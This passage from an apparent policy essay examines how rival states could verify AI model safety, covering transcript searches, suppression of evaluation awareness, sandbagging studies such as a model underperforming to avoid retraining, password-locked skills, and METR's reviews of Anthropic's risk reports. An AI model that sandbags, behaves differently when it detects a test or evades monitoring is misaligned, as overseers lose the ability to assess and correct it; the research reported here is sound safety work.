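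These cases also show that a developer's records contain much more evidence than a test suite does. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. A random sample of 1,000 of those transcripts would have had only about a 2% chance of including any of the three. But the search missed a group of transcripts that contained the fourth incident, and Anthropic found that group only while preparing material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and their risks. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. An inspector who relied on such a search would need to know that the developer had handed over all its records, and Anthropic at first could not be sure that its own search covered everything.

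A model gets the most real use after public release. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) accepted in March that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but METR would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. An agreement that requires a test before release cannot use this evidence. It could instead allow a limited release first and a full one later, though a model with a long-term aim could also behave well during the limited release.

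### Inside the model and its training

If a model's behaviour has several possible explanations, an inspector might look for evidence inside the model. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic identified internal activity associated with the model's awareness of being evaluated, suppressed it, and reran its behavioural audits. If a model behaves much worse after such a change, its original score depended on recognising the test, but if it behaves the same, the score becomes more believable.

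The experiment comes closer to measuring the effect of awareness than a count of how often a model mentions a test. But researchers can find only the kind of activity they know how to look for, and suppressing it can change other things about the model. A developer could also train the model so that the usual signs disappear. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

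Examining a model's internals requires access to its weights, so rivals would probably have to do it inside a secure enclave. Interpretability research moves quickly, and the two sides would have to renegotiate the code each time a better method appeared. Anthropic's experiment on a model with a hidden aim suggests that the effort may be worthwhile.

Inspecting how a model was trained would be more useful against a dishonest developer than against a model with a hidden aim. If a laboratory has trained its model to do badly on flaw-finding, there should be files containing the wrong answers or a program that rewarded them. Either would be much better evidence than a low score on a secret test. But an inspector would have to search a huge amount of material, including some of the developer's most valuable secrets, and would need to know that the records were complete.

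Even complete records would not identify the goal, because they show which answers the developer rewarded, and all three models in the earlier example would have given those answers.

### Testing only what a model can do

An agreement could avoid the question of goals by testing only for capabilities. If a model can't plan an attack on a power station, it makes little difference whether it would try. A high score is also good evidence of ability, as long as the model didn't find the answers or exploit a loophole.

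A low score, which counts as a pass here, is weaker evidence because the developer or the model may be sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. In 2024 Apollo Research gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiplication problems along with a document it could read. When the document gave the model a reason to do well, it solved 99% of the problems. When the document said that a score above 50% would lead to retraining that removed its skill at arithmetic, it solved 34%. Because the document openly stated the reason to underperform, the result shows that a model could sandbag, but not how often models do so in ordinary tests.

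Evaluators can make sandbagging harder by briefly training the model on correct solutions. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues built models that showed a skill only when the prompt included a password. A few good examples were often enough to restore the skill without the password. A model hiding a dangerous skill should therefore improve quickly under such training, while one that lacks the skill should need much more. The method again requires access to the weights, and it has not been tested on a model that a state designed to resist retraining.

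Capability tests also become less able to rule out dangerous abilities as models improve. Anthropic could easily rule out a dangerous level of ability in automated AI research if a model scored below certain thresholds, but by February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had roughly reached them. Anthropic then relied mainly on its staff's impressions of longer tasks and on a survey of employees. Those may be reasonable grounds for a company's own decision, but a rival state would be unlikely to accept a survey of the developer's staff.

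A low score is most convincing when the evaluator has tried hard to bring out the skill and the model is also weak at related tasks. For example, if a model finds almost no security flaws, that result is suspicious if the model writes excellent software, but probably accurate if it writes software badly too.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In its August report, Anthropic tries to combine these kinds of evidence. The section on misalignment, meaning models that act on aims their developer did not intend, makes eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent some of the harm if it existed. The evidence comes from tests, how Anthropic trained the models, and experience with earlier ones. According to *Anthropic's August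 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary, the company raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low".

On 20 October METR published an outside assessment of that section, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but they agreed mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, not because of the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk, and examples withheld from the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

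This verdict is more useful than a pass because it separates the conclusion from the reasons for it, and the reasons show how long the conclusion is likely to last. If the risk is low because the models aren't capable enough, a much more capable successor needs a new assessment even if it gives identical answers on a refusal test. A certificate under an agreement could include the same information, listing separately what the model was unable to do and what it was able to do but did not.

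The terms of the review would not satisfy a rival state. Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage. It did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions, but a government with the same power might well have used it to block or cut an unfavourable review.

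METR had already raised doubts in its March review. According to METR (2026), its main disagreement with Anthropic was about how sensitive the alignment assessment was, since evaluation awareness could have kept the assessment from detecting bad behaviour.

More access does not remove the problem, either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on confidential evidence about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic remained uncertain about what it meant. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. Under an agreement between the United States and China, those other developers would include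 the ones whose government had to be convinced.
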